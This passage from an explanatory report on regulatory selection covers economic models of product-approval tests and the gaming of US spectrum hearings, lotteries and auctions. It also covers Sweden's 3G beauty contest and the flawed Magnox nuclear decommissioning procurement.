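The regulator can also offer several tests at different prices, as in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), and learn something about the firm from its choice. Or it can make the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. If an application costs 10 million, a result that unfit firms get 8% of the time could earn a limited licence worth 50 million, and a stronger result that they get 1% of the time could earn a full licence worth 500 million. An unfit firm would expect to receive 9 million, which is less than the application costs, so it wouldn't apply.

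### Applicants who give up too soon

So far the test has had a fixed length. In practice a firm often decides how long to keep testing, and it may give up on a good product after some unlucky test results.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a firm that pays for research and publishes the results as they arrive. The firm profits from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains only if it is good. They compare three arrangements, which roughly match the history of US drug regulation:

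- *The firm decides when to stop.* It makes one take-it-or-leave-it request. Before 1938, drug makers could largely choose when to go to market.
- *The regulator can keep asking for more.* The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained this power gradually after a 1938 law.
- *The regulator commits to a standard in advance.* The FDA has done this since amendments passed in 1962.

If research is free and nobody minds waiting, the first arrangement leads to too many false approvals. Suppose half of all products are good, and the regulator loses nine times as much by approving a bad product as it gains by approving a good one. The regulator will approve a product once it is 90% likely to be good, so the firm keeps testing until the probability reaches 90% or falls to zero. All of the good products and 11% of the bad ones are approved. This leaves the regulator no better off than if it had rejected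 everything. Under the third arrangement, the regulator can insist on complete evidence and make no errors.

Research is rarely free, though, and when firms must pay for it they quit too early under all three arrangements, because the evidence also benefits the regulator. The second arrangement is worse for both sides than the third, because a regulator who can always ask for more evidence sets a very high standard, and firms that expect this give up sooner. Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is expensive enough, even letting the firm decide can be best for society, since it causes the fewest false rejections. But they count the firm's profits as part of society's gain, and letting the firm decide looks much less attractive when a false approval could be a disaster.

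### Standards that fall as the evidence gets worse

Henry and Ottaviani's regulator must keep the same standard throughout. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, finds that the best rule starts with a fixed standard and lowers it only when the firm is about to quit, by just enough to keep the firm testing. The standard never goes back up. If the evidence gets bad enough, the regulator rejects the product.

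Suppose again that half of all products are good, and that a firm facing a 99% standard gives up when the probability that its product is good falls to 20%. If nobody discounts the future, the same firm facing a 95% standard would carry on until the probability was about 15%. The results are:

| Standard | Good products abandoned | Bad products approved |
|---|---|---|
| 99% throughout | 25% | 0.8% |
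| 95% throughout | 16% | 4.4% |
| 99%, cut to 95% if the probability falls to 20% | 17% | 1.2% |

The third rule saves nearly as many good products as the second and lets through far fewer bad ones, because it is lenient only towards firms that would otherwise quit. Of the products approved after the cut, 5% are bad, compared with 1% of those approved before it. McClellan likewise predicts more false approvals among products that took a long time to approve.

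Lowering the standard from 99% to 95% in all cases is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad approval is less than about 2.3 times the benefit of a good one. Lowering it only for firms about to quit is worthwhile if the harm is up to 19 times the benefit. Above 19 times, the regulator shouldn't approve anything at 95%, even if this means losing some good products.

McClellan gives the example of Alzheimer's drugs. After many failed trials discouraged companies from investing, the FDA proposed in 2018 to drop one of its criteria for success.

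The best rule changes if the firm knows something about its product before testing begins. The regulator may then offer confident firms a fast track with a lower standard for approval but also a failure threshold. A firm whose results fall to that threshold can continue, but must then meet a higher standard than before. A firm that only pretends to be confident is more likely to reach the threshold, so the prospect of a higher standard deters it from choosing the fast track, without any payment. The FDA's accelerated approval programme is similar, since a drug can lose its place in it if later trials have disappointing results.

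A firm's private knowledge also affects who should pay for testing. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, higher testing costs only make it quit sooner. If it knows more, higher costs can help the regulator tell good firms from bad, which is a reason to make firms pay for their own tests.

### When the regulator can't commit

Tetenov models a regulator that announces a standard and sticks to it. Carpenter and Ting model one that decides only after seeing the application, and firms choose which products to submit based on how they expect it to decide.

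In their model, making applications more expensive leads to more false approvals, the opposite of what Tetenov's rule would suggest. The regulator takes the expense as a sign of quality and approves more readily, which encourages weaker firms to keep applying.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the regulator can't tell good firms from weak ones and would approve every applicant if only good firms applied. Weak firms would then apply too, and the regulator would start rejecting some applicants. The approval rate settles where a weak firm just breaks even by applying. For a licence worth 1 billion, that rate is 5% if applying costs 50 million and 20% if it costs 200 million. The share of weak firms among applicants is the same in both cases, because it must leave the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting. Quadrupling the application cost therefore quadruples the number of false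 approvals, while reducing the share of good applicants wrongly rejected from 95% to 80%.

A high fee therefore works as a deterrent only if the regulator doesn't relax the standard in response.

Carpenter and Ting also predict that the rate of false approvals depends on firm size, because large firms can experiment more cheaply. After short development, false approvals should be more common among large firms' products. After long development, they should be more common among small firms' products, since a regulator assumes that a small firm wouldn't have paid for so much research on a weak product.

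A test of this prediction on FDA approvals counted later safety warnings and withdrawals in other countries as signs of error. Among larger companies' drugs with long development times, errors did fall on both measures as the company's experience grew. The evidence on drugs with short development times was mixed, and one of the samples had only 18 drugs. A later warning also doesn't necessarily mean that the regulator made a bad decision, because safety problems can emerge even when a drug was approved on good evidence.

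### A fee and a hard limit

The models so far assume that the regulator knows how testing produces evidence. With a new technology, the regulator may not know what the developer will discover, how fast, or whether anyone can learn about the danger before it is too late. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule with the best guaranteed result whatever the developer learns.

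In this model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer privately learns about which it is while developing it, can't reverse development, and always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would like. The best rule is to charge a fixed fee at the start, charge nothing more as development proceeds, and ban development beyond a set limit.

For example, suppose the technology is 60% likely to be beneficial. Each unit of development gives the regulator and the developer a gain of 1 each if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 1 each if it is harmful. If it is harmful, other people also suffer damage of 0.01 times the square of the level reached. Given what the regulator knows at the start, the best limit is 50 units, where the expected total for the regulator and the developer is highest. The fee is the developer's expected profit at that level, which is 10. With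 this limit and fee, the regulator expects to gain at least 10, including the fee, whatever the developer learns. With neither, a developer who learned nothing would go as far as it could. If that were 1,000 units, the regulator would expect to lose 3,800.

Because extra development costs nothing below the limit, the developer stops early only if it has bad news, when the regulator would also want it to stop. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. If a harmful technology rarely goes wrong, each month without a problem makes the developer a little more confident. At 65% confidence, the developer in the example would continue to 1,000 units, while a regulator with the same belief would stop at about 43.

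Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the rule to a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try out new products within set limits while exempt from some of the usual rules. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up sandboxes for financial technology, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to create them for AI.

The main drawback is that the limit also stops developers who have good reason for confidence. A developer who became 99% sure that the technology was beneficial would still have to stop at 50 units, although a regulator with the same information would let it go on to 1,000. The regulator can't rely on the developer's stated confidence, since a weakly optimistic developer would say the same thing. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose moving the limit only in response to what the regulator itself learns, which requires expertise inside the agency.

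The rule also fails if the regulator can't measure how far development has gone, or if the starting estimate of 60% is badly wrong. It does little to help the regulator choose between firms, because it limits the damage from a false approval instead of making one less likely. A fee that takes the whole expected profit will also exclude fit firms that don't have the cash.

### After the licence

All these tests take place before approval, and most of them assess a product. A firm can pass with a sound design and cut its safety budget the following year. The money it spent on the test gives it no reason to maintain that budget, because it can't recover the money either way.

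The prospect of losing its licence can restrain a licensed firm. Suppose cutting corners would save 30 million, and the regulator has a 2% chance of noticing and revoking a licence worth 1 billion. The firm's expected loss is 20 million, less than the saving, so it cuts corners. If the licence were worth 2 billion, the expected loss would be 40 million and the firm would not cut corners. A more valuable licence therefore makes licensed firms easier to control, although it also makes unfit firms harder to keep out. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) studies how to combine testing before approval with later withdrawal and liability. Withdrawal is most useful when harm builds up gradually, and of little use when the first sign of trouble is a disaster.

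### Regulators with their own interests

The models also assume that the regulator cares about the product's benefits and harms. An agency may instead come to serve the industry it oversees, which is called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that capture is the normal result, because a few firms gain a great deal from favourable rules while the cost to each member of the public is too small to fight over.

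Regulatory capture can cause either selection error. An applicant wants an easier test. If an unfit firm has a 3% chance of passing the 50 million test, it expects to lose 20 million by applying. If spending another 20 million on lobbying would raise its chance to 10%, it expects to gain 30 million, and the test no longer deters it. Firms that already have licences want a harder test because it keeps out competitors. Stigler thought that industries with enough political power would use it to control entry, which in licensing means more false rejections.

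Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled regulatory capture formally in 1991. In their model, an agency sometimes finds evidence about a firm that the legislature can't see, and the firm can reward the agency for hiding it. Suppose an inspector finds that a firm is unfit for its licence, which is worth 1 billion to the firm, and that favours such as a well-paid job later are worth only half as much to the inspector as they cost the firm. The firm could still offer favours worth up to 500 million to the inspector, far more than any government would pay an inspector for honesty. Laffont and Tirole's other remedy is to reduce what the firm gains from concealment, even if that weakens its incentive to be efficient. Publishing the test results would also help, because the inspector could then hide less.

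## What does spectrum show when hearings, lotteries and auctions are compared?

The US government awarded radio licences by comparative hearing from 1927, by lottery in the 1980s and by auction from 1994, and applicants found ways to game all three methods. This history is evidence of how applicants actually respond to selection rules, which the models in the earlier sections only predict.

### How a comparative hearing worked

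In the early 1920s the Secretary of Commerce licensed everyone who wanted to broadcast and restricted only the frequency, place and time. In 1926 a court ruled that the Secretary had no power to impose even those limits, and chaos followed. Congress passed the Radio Act the next year, which required officials to award licences according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity". *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, describes how rival applicants then argued their cases at hearings, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over in 1934.

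The phrase gave officials little guidance. In 1965 the FCC published six factors for broadcast hearings: how many other media the applicant controlled, whether the owners would work full-time at the station, the proposed programmes, the applicant's past record, efficient use of the frequency, and character. Petro's *A New Trial for Solomon* recounts that two commissioners immediately saw problems. Robert E. Lee objected that a winner could sell the station to someone who would have lost the hearing. Rosel Hyde predicted that applicants would tailor their proposals to the published factors, leaving the FCC to decide on trivial differences.

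Of the six, the promise that owners would manage their own station often settled the case. The FCC called this integration. It reasoned that owners on the spot would have stronger incentives, take more interest and hear more about what the community wanted. Each owner who promised to work at the station earned

10,000 × (share of the firm owned) × (hours per week ÷ 40)²

points, and the FCC added up the points for each applicant. It treated a lead of 1,250 as clear, and neither experience nor local knowledge could overcome a clear lead. These are some of the scores the formula gave:

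| Proposed owner-manager | Hours per week | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sole owner who knows nothing about broadcasting or the town | 40 | 10,000 |
| Sole owner who is a veteran broadcaster and lifelong resident | 36 | 8,100 |
| Sole owner working part-time | 30 | 5,625 |
| Partner with full control but 10% of the equity | 40 | 10,000 |

The first two rows come from *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission*, in which Judge Williams (1993) pointed out that the novice would easily win the preference. In a real case, an applicant whose owner-manager had 31 years of broadcasting experience lost to a rival whose owners had none.

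### How applicants gamed the hearing

The last row of the table also reflects a real case. The FCC ignored investors who had no say in running the firm, so a general partner who had paid $10 for 10% of the equity earned full credit. If the formula had counted money at stake instead of control, that partner would have scored 1,000.

The hours were even easier to inflate, because the FCC usually took the applicant's word for them. Winners had to report any departure from their promises only once, a year after the station began test broadcasts. They apparently faced no penalty unless they had misrepresented their intentions in the application. After a year of operation they could sell to anyone, including an absentee owner. Someone who obtained a station for the price of some legal and engineering work could therefore sell it a year later for several million dollars.

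The *Bechtel* case concerned an FM station in the small town of Selbyville, Delaware. To win points, co-owners who were best friends swore not to consult each other. Relatives who knew the business agreed not to help the inexperienced family member who was supposed to run the station. Wealthy retirees promised to move to small summer towns where they had no connections. Of the four applicants, only Susan Bechtel did not promise to manage the station personally. She lost, although her station would have reached 21% more people than the winner's.

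In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington told the FCC to explain why the preference still served the public, and in 1993 the court struck it down as arbitrary. After 28 years the FCC had no evidence that the preference had produced any of its supposed benefits. According to Bechtel, the FCC had never tried to find out how long winners kept to their plans. Bechtel repeatedly challenged the FCC to name one winner who had kept the promise for an appreciable time, and it didn't. The FCC also had no data to justify squaring the hours.

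Williams also argued more broadly that if officials identified the traits of successful broadcasters, applicants would adopt or fake them, and the traits would stop predicting success. This is a serious problem for any published criterion that is easy to imitate, but a smaller one for criteria that officials can check for themselves, such as how many people a transmitter of a given height and power will reach. The court struck down only the integration preference and ordered the FCC to reconsider Bechtel's application without it.

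In practice the ruling ended the old system. Petro counts at least 48 hearings that stalled when the FCC suspended them, and notes that some contests had already lasted more than ten years. About 80 cases settled during a 90-day period when the FCC lifted its cap on what an applicant could pay its rivals to withdraw. The applicants were in effect buying the licences from each other instead of from the public. In 1998 the FCC decided to use auctions to settle the older commercial broadcast applications that were still pending.

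Hearings for mobile phone licences, which used different criteria, worked no better. The trade outlet RCR Wireless reports that one applicant won the Los Angeles licence because it proposed 24 transmitter cells instead of 23.

### What the lotteries attracted

Congress authorised lotteries in 1982, on the theory that they would be quick and that it didn't matter which minimally qualified applicant won. Some first-round winners of cellular licences made tens of millions of dollars by luck alone, which showed everyone what a licence was worth. Then came the speculative applications described in the first section. Bazelon and colleagues add that licences to provide a data service drew more than 60,000 applications.

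Arithmetic explains these numbers. If a licence is worth $10 million and an application costs $1,000, entering is worthwhile until there are 10,000 applications. By then the applicants have together spent $10 million to win a $10 million prize. Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, make the same complaint about hearings, where applicants spent money on lawyers, engineers and lobbying. An auction also makes applicants pay, but the government can use that money, whereas the time spent on a losing application is lost.

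The FCC tried to stop people from getting several chances in the same lottery. According to RCR Wireless, its precautions encouraged other abuses, including "greenmail", in which someone makes trouble for a rival in order to be paid to stop.

A stricter entry test or a large application fee would have kept many speculators out, but the FCC would then have had to examine applicants closely, which the lottery was supposed to avoid.

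### Speed is not selection quality

The FCC told Congress in a 1997 report that awarding a licence had taken an average of 720 days by comparative hearing, 412 by lottery and 233 by auction. These figures measure the time from application to award, according to Gregson's *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. They are often used to argue for auctions, and the FCC (1999) cited them again in a letter to Congress.

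The average times for hearings, lotteries and auctions leave out the time spent making the rules. The FCC wrote in a 1999 letter that it normally took one and a half to two years to go from proposing the rules for an auction to depositing the money. That is much closer to the 720 days for a hearing, although hearings needed rules as well. The averages also count a licence as awarded even if the winner never built anything. They come from different periods and different mixes of licences, because the FCC mostly used the methods one after another.

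The main problem with judging procedures by speed is that a fast one can pick the wrong firm. A draw that took one afternoon would be faster than all three averages. The number of winners who soon sell their licences is a better measure, though still rough, because a quick sale suggests that someone else could make better use of the licence. The FCC reported fewer such sales after auctions, which is some evidence that auctions picked firms that wanted to run networks.

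### How bidders gamed the auctions

The FCC sold many licences at once and kept bidding open on all of them until nobody raised a bid on any. This helped firms assemble networks covering several regions, but it also let them see and respond to each other's bids.

Some bidders used the last digits of their bids to send messages. Fox and Bajari cite research by Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz, who found this in the auction of the D, E and F blocks of mobile phone licences, which ended in 1997. A firm that wanted a rival to stay out of market 123 could threaten it by outbidding it in another market with a figure ending in 123. Bidders in that auction paid $0.33 per person for each megahertz of bandwidth, compared with $0.51 for the A and B blocks two years earlier. The signalling may explain only part of the difference, because the later licences were smaller and more spectrum was already on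 the market. An auctioneer can block this code by accepting only round numbers.

A bidder in Turkey exploited a worse flaw. The government sold two licences in sequence and made the price of the first the minimum price for the second. The first winner bid so much that nobody would pay that much for the second, which kept out a competitor.

Small-business discounts gave US bidders a reason to hide who controlled them. In an auction that ended in 2015, two small companies called Northstar and SNR won licences for $13.3 billion and claimed discounts worth $3.3 billion. The satellite television company DISH Network held 85% of the equity in each. The FCC decided that DISH also controlled them and refused the discounts, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding on control in 2017. A similar method had worked in broadcast hearings, where a partner with little money in the firm could count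 as its owner, but here the FCC examined who actually controlled the companies.

The most expensive failure came from bidders who couldn't pay. In 1996 the FCC sold the C block, 493 licences reserved for small businesses and other favoured groups, and let winners pay over ten years at low interest, with no principal due for the first six. They bid $10.2 billion in total, or $1.35 per person per megahertz, well over twice the price of the similar A and B licences that larger firms had bought a year earlier.

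Instalments encourage high bids because a winner can give up the licence and stop paying if it loses value. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either 200 or 50, with equal chances. A firm that pays in full at the start can bid up to 125 without expecting a loss. A firm that puts down 10%, and can give up the licence instead of paying the rest, can bid up to about 182.

Two winners defaulted immediately, and the FCC had to sell 18 licences again. Pocket Communications, the second-largest winner, sought bankruptcy protection while owing $1.3 billion on 43 licences. NextWave, the largest winner, had bid about $4.7 billion and also went bankrupt. The FCC tried to take back NextWave's licences, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that it couldn't cancel a bankrupt company's licences for failure to pay. The two sides settled in 2004, and early the next year the FCC sold the licences it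 had recovered.

Most of the C-block spectrum lay unused until then. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009), in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, estimate that this cost US consumers $67 billion between 1997 and 2003, more than six times what the winners had promised to pay. Their simulation assumes that consumers would have benefited from the extra spectrum as early as 1997, which seems generous because networks take years to build. But even a quarter of that sum would exceed all the C-block bids.

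The FCC's 1997 report made the problem look less serious, stating that non-payment had left only 3.3% of its 4,368 licences (about 144) unassigned. But that figure counts a rural paging licence the same as a mobile phone licence for New York, and it dates from before the main bankruptcy cases ended.

Kwerel and Strack argue that a winner's bankruptcy should hurt only its investors, since somebody else can take over a useful licence, but that this requires clear laws to prevent long disputes over ownership. The C block licences were caught in such disputes because those laws were missing. Requiring the full price at the start would have avoided much of the trouble, and the FCC later suspended instalment payments.

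### Sweden's promises

In 2000 Sweden held a beauty contest to award its licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, the first designed for fast internet access. The contest was unusually easy to score, so the winners' promises can be compared with what they built.

*Non-Legal Aspects of Legally Controlled Decision-Making* (Larsson, 2008) describes how the Swedish regulator assessed ten applicants in two stages. It first checked whether they had the money, expertise and technical plans to build a network, and five failed. It then gave the other five points for how much of the country they promised to cover and how soon. It had decided against a high minimum requirement because it feared that firms wouldn't apply.

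The second stage was therefore a kind of auction in which firms bid promises instead of money. Each of the four winners promised to reach at least 8.86 million people, or 99.98% of the population, by the end of 2003. Each paid an administration fee of about 100,000 kronor, according to IT World Canada, while the average German licence cost 8.5 billion euros.

Within two years some of the winners wanted to change the terms. CORDIS's *Information society developments in EU suffer 3G blow* reports that Orange asked for three more years and a lower target of 8.3 million people. The Independent's *Sweden rejects 3G delay for Vodafone* reports that Vodafone's Swedish company asked for two more years and the regulator refused.

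At the deadline, the three operators still building had reached between 66% and 74% of the promised number. *Between Daring and Deliberating* (Larsson, 2008) found that the first reported full coverage in December 2006 and the other two by June 2007. The work took about twice as long as agreed. The regulator could have imposed a considerable fine but punished nobody. The operators blamed local councils for being slow to approve masts, but Larsson shows that this can't explain the gaps in some areas. The delay also made the promise slightly easier to keep, because people were moving to the cities, where the operators already had masts.

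The contest did not settle who would build the networks either. Telia, one of the country's three leading mobile operators, won no licence and lost its appeal in court. It then formed a joint network company with Tele2, one of the winners. Orange, another winner, decided not to build a network. RCR Wireless' *Swedish 3G license holder takes on second license* (2004) reports that Orange agreed to sell its licence to the joint company, which Tele2 then owned with Telia's successor. The sale would give Telia's successor a share in two of the four licences.

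Even so, the beauty contest wasn't a failure for Swedish phone users. Sweden's operators broke their promises but still covered almost the whole population by mid-2007, while Britain's auction rules required winners to cover 80% by that year. An exaggerated promise can be useful if the firm eventually keeps it. But it distorts selection, because an honest applicant who promised 95% by 2005 would have scored fewer points than one who promised 99.98% by 2003 and delivered it in 2007.

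### Did countries that held auctions do worse?

In *The effects of spectrum allocation mechanisms on market outcomes*, Kuroda and Baquero Forero (2017) compare 47 countries that awarded mobile phone spectrum by auction or beauty contest between 2000 and 2008. They find that the share of people using 3G phones was 1.04 to 8.95% lower in the countries that held auctions. They conclude that auctions held to raise public money also do consumers some harm.

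Comparing simple averages could be badly misleading. Suppose 30% of people in rich countries and 10% in poor countries buy 3G phones, however the spectrum is awarded. If eight of ten beauty contests took place in rich countries but only four of ten auctions did, average take-up would be 26% after beauty contests and 18% after auctions, so auctions would appear to reduce take-up even though they had no effect.

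Kuroda and Baquero Forero therefore use two statistical methods to estimate the effect of a policy that was not randomly assigned. Both are semi-parametric, meaning they make fewer assumptions than usual about the shape of the relationships in the data. An earlier study, *Treatment effects analysis of the third generation mobile phones spectrum auction* (Baquero and Kuroda, 2011), used a related method called matching, which compares each country that held an auction with similar countries that held beauty contests, then corrects for the remaining measured differences. It also found lower 3G take-up after auctions and suggested weaker competition as a possible reason.

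These methods can correct only for differences that somebody has measured. In the example above, they would remove the false effect if the data included income. But governments also chose their procedures for reasons that are hard to measure. According to Ericsson's *Historic highs*, the prevailing view in Sweden was that mobile phones should bring social benefits rather than mainly revenue. Swedish law also limited licence fees to the regulator's administrative costs. A government with those priorities might have pushed for fast construction under any procedure. *Spectrum licensing and flexible beauty contest designs* (Madden, Bohlin and Tran, 2013) finds that regulators who held beauty contests did aim to get networks built. The difference in take-up could therefore come partly from coverage duties, which a government can also attach to auctioned licences.

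Licence fees also varied widely within both groups of countries, those that held auctions and those that held beauty contests. Revenue from six European auctions in 2000 ranged from 20 euros per person in Switzerland to over 600 in Britain and Germany (Klemperer 2002). If debts from high bids slow investment, the effect should be large in Germany and almost absent in Switzerland. Some beauty contests charged substantial fees too. A table from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists fees totalling about $360 million for Portugal's four licences.

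Finally, Kuroda and Baquero Forero looked at seven outcomes. With seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 30% chance that at least one will show an effect that isn't there. The earlier study found the same pattern, but this adds only a little support because the two studies have the same authors and cover many of the same events.

### Arguments and evidence on the other side

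Economists who favour auctions reply that a licence fee is a sunk cost, meaning money the firm can't get back, so it doesn't affect the price the firm charges. Binmore and Klemperer argue that if the government suddenly refunded the fees, with interest, ten years after the auction, the companies would keep charging the most profitable price and the refund would go to their shareholders.

Binmore and Klemperer also argue that the high price of its German licence gave the Spanish company Telefónica no reason to invest less in Germany. Telefónica and its partners had spent over $7 billion on that licence and almost nothing on one in Spain. Binmore and Klemperer accept that high fees could in theory slow investment if firms had trouble borrowing, but they doubt that firms gave up many highly profitable projects for this reason.

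Some US evidence supports their view that paying for a licence does not raise prices. Kwerel and Strack report that within a given market, mobile operators that got their licences by hearing or lottery charged no less than those that bought theirs from other firms or at auction. They also saw no price rise when a firm paid a large sum for a licence that the previous holder had received for nothing. Both worked for the FCC, which ran the auctions, and they give examples instead of a full statistical analysis. But comparing operators in the same market avoids many of the problems with comparing countries.

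The sunk-cost argument is only about the effect of the payment, not whether auctions choose the right firms. As an earlier section explained, an auction may select for bold firms or firms short of assets, and refunding every fee would not change that. *Allocating essential inputs* (Rey and Salant, 2024) also shows in theory that standard auctions can allocate spectrum quite differently from the way that is best for consumers or for society, because how a government divides spectrum affects how much firms compete afterwards.

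Hazlett and Muñoz think the debate focuses too much on procedure. They studied quarterly data from 1999 to 2003 for 28 countries, 19 of which used auctions. They modelled the price of a phone call using the amount of spectrum in use, market concentration, population density and other factors, including whether the country held auctions. More spectrum and more competition were associated with lower prices.

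The model gives estimates of what different policies are worth. The British auction raised about $34 billion. If each dollar of licence revenue avoids 33 cents of economic damage that other taxes would have done, the benefit to society was about $11 billion. Phone users gained about $39 billion from the spectrum being made available, and they would have gained that under any procedure that put it to equally good use.

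Belgium and Greece show how a government can harm consumers by concentrating on revenue. In 2001 each offered four licences with a minimum price, sold three to the existing operators and left the fourth unused. Hazlett and Muñoz estimate that giving the fourth licence free to a new competitor would have made consumers better off by about $2.2 billion in Belgium and $3.0 billion in Greece. The social benefit of the revenue from the three licences sold was about $0.14 billion in each country. Even dividing the unused spectrum among the existing operators would have been worth $1.3 billion in Belgium and $1.9 billion in Greece.

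Hazlett and Muñoz still consider auctions generally better than beauty contests or lotteries, but their data don't test this strongly. No country in the sample changed its procedure during the period, so Hazlett and Muñoz can't compare the same country before and after a change. They have to infer the effect of auctions from lasting differences between countries, which brings back the problem of unmeasured causes. Their stronger finding is that the amount of spectrum and the number of competitors matter a great deal. In a follow-up paper, *What Really Matters in Spectrum Allocation Design*, Hazlett, Muñoz and Avanzini (2011) likewise conclude that consumers gain overwhelmingly from the market for phone services, not from licence revenue.

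Together, the cross-country studies give weak evidence that auctions slowed the spread of 3G phones a little. The case that auctions select better than hearings rests mostly on US experience, where regulators held slow hearings and chose winners on grounds that had little to do with running a station or a network.

### What carries over to dangerous technologies

These studies compare prices, phone use, revenue and delay, not harm to outsiders. Even a perfect study of 3G licences couldn't show which procedure selects firms with fewer accidents.

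The evidence on applicants' behavior is more useful because it depends less on the technology. Broadcasters promised a 40-hour week, Swedish operators promised coverage and DISH's partners claimed to be small businesses, all because the rules rewarded such claims. An applicant to build a reactor could promise a large safety department for the same reason. The official can guard against this by rewarding only what inspectors can verify before the award, or by punishing broken promises afterwards.

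Regulators may find it harder to punish licence holders when there are few of them. The Swedish regulator wanted four national networks, and a heavy fine or a cancelled licence could have left it with fewer. A government that depends on one company for a dangerous but important technology would be in a weaker position still. It would have more reason to punish a broken promise, because the promise might concern safety, but it would have no other supplier.

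Resale corrected many mistakes in awarding spectrum, but it could create them in licensing high-risk technologies, because the highest offer for a careful firm's licence may come from a firm that expects to save money on safety. Commissioner Lee objected in 1965 that a winner could sell to someone who would have lost, and such a sale would then be a safety problem. The regulator would have to examine anyone buying a licence, or a company that holds one, as strictly as it examined the original applicant.

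Bankruptcy is also more serious for a reactor developer than for a spectrum licensee. NextWave's frequencies did no damage during the litigation over them, but an unfinished or abandoned reactor still needs guards, maintenance and eventually dismantling. A government would therefore have to collect the money for that before work began.

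## What has happened when dangerous work was awarded by competition?

Three later competitions involved far more danger than radio licensing: a contract to dismantle old British nuclear power stations, NASA's choice of companies to fly astronauts, and a US programme to get new test reactors running by July 2026.

### What the Magnox competition scored

In 2012 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body that cleans up Britain's old nuclear sites, began a competition for a contract to manage two research sites and ten power stations with Magnox reactors, an early British design. The contract was worth up to £6.2 billion over 14 years. Taking out the spent fuel removes about 99% of the radioactive hazard at such a site, but what remains can be highly contaminated, and the records are often poor. At one station, Hinkley Point A, nobody knew exactly how much waste was in the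 storage vaults.

The winner would temporarily own the companies that held the sites' nuclear licences. The nuclear regulator therefore kept its control over safety, and the competition decided only who would manage the work.

The High Court judgment on the competition, by Fraser (2016), in *Energysolutions EU Ltd v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority*, sets out how the NDA divided the marks:

| Part of the bid | Share of marks |
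|---|---|
| Target cost for the first phase | 48% |
| Evidence supporting the costs | 16% |
| Technical plans | 16% |
| Contract terms | 10% |
| Management | 10% |

The management criterion covered health, safety and the environment, but only as pass or fail, so a bidder with an outstanding safety plan gained no advantage over one whose plan was barely adequate.

The NDA published the formula that turned a promised saving into marks. According to the Holliday Inquiry (2021), an independent investigation ordered by the government, the NDA expected bidders to offer savings of 10 to 20%. The formula gave full marks for a saving of 35% and none for a saving above 40%, because the NDA would not have believed it. All four bidders chose target costs that implied savings close to 35%. They therefore received similar marks for savings, which made up almost half the total, although the savings on offer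 differed by millions of pounds.

A low bid also carried less risk than usual for the bidder. The NDA would reimburse all the winner's allowed costs and would adjust the target after the award, once the winner had seen the real state of the sites. An overrun reduced the winner's fee only if the target did not change. *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's Magnox contract* (National Audit Office, 2017) notes that the NDA had warned in its own business case that firms might bid low and raise their estimates later.

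### How a bid that should have failed won

The NDA's rules contained more than 700 scoring criteria, so its evaluators had to give over 2,800 separate marks across the four bids, using at least 20 marking methods. More than 300 of the criteria were thresholds, and a bidder who failed any one of them was disqualified.

So many thresholds make false rejections likely. Suppose a good bidder has a 99.5% chance of passing each of 300 thresholds, independently. It has a 22% chance of passing them all, and if four such bidders competed, there is a 37% chance that all four would be rejected.

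In March 2014 the NDA announced that Cavendish Fluor Partnership (CFP) had won, scoring 86.48%. A consortium called Reactor Site Solutions (RSS) came second with 85.42%. EnergySolutions, a member of RSS that already ran the ten power stations, sued.

Fraser found that CFP should have failed two thresholds. One concerned how the bidder would support the NDA's national programmes, and the other required a large chart summarising the bid, including the cost of suppliers. When the evaluators realised during marking that the rules would exclude CFP, they asked the NDA's competition team for guidance and then gave CFP marks high enough to pass. Fraser called this "fudging", meaning that the NDA chose an outcome and manipulated the evaluation to reach it.

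Ordinary marking errors also favoured CFP. For example, both consortia left the same two systems off their lists of critical equipment, but the evaluators marked down only RSS. With the errors corrected, RSS scored 91.48% and CFP 85.56%. RSS would have won by about six points even if the NDA had been allowed to ignore the thresholds.

CFP had no part in the marking, so none of this was gaming on its part. The court later said it had not found bad faith, and the Holliday Inquiry found no sign that the NDA preferred CFP. The inquiry concluded that the evaluators wanted to keep the competition going. They had only four bidders, and one evaluator told the court that some thresholds had turned out to matter far more than anyone intended when writing them.

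Fraser and the inquiry disagree about how much the chart mattered. The inquiry could not understand why the NDA would exclude a bidder over a summary of information found elsewhere in the bid. Fraser had already rejected that kind of argument, because the NDA had described these requirements as critically important and could not decide otherwise after opening the bids. Both points seem right. The chart was a poor reason to reject anyone, but quietly waiving the rule was unfair to bidders who had followed it, and they would never have found out without a lawsuit.

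The NDA had many checks that might have caught this. Two internal audits and four outside reviews rated the process green or amber-green, but none examined whether the marking complied with procurement law. The NDA's lawyers compared the marks with the evaluators' written reasons and found inconsistencies. They reported these to the evaluators, but nobody tracked whether the evaluators dealt with them.

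### What the mistake cost, and how the winner did

The National Audit Office put the cost to taxpayers at more than £122 million. The NDA paid £97.3 million to settle with the two members of RSS, and spent £13.8 million on advisers and £10.8 million on its own staff's time.

Meanwhile the expected cost of the work rose from £3.8 billion in CFP's bid to £6.0 billion by 2017. This looks like a classic case of a low bidder raising its price after winning, but CFP was responsible for only a small part of the increase:

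- £1.2 billion came from the NDA's over-optimistic assumptions about the state of the sites, which it had told every bidder to use.
- £0.7 billion came from waste and asbestos that nobody could measure before the work began.
- £0.3 billion came from work that CFP had overlooked. The NDA paid the cost of this work but no fee for it.

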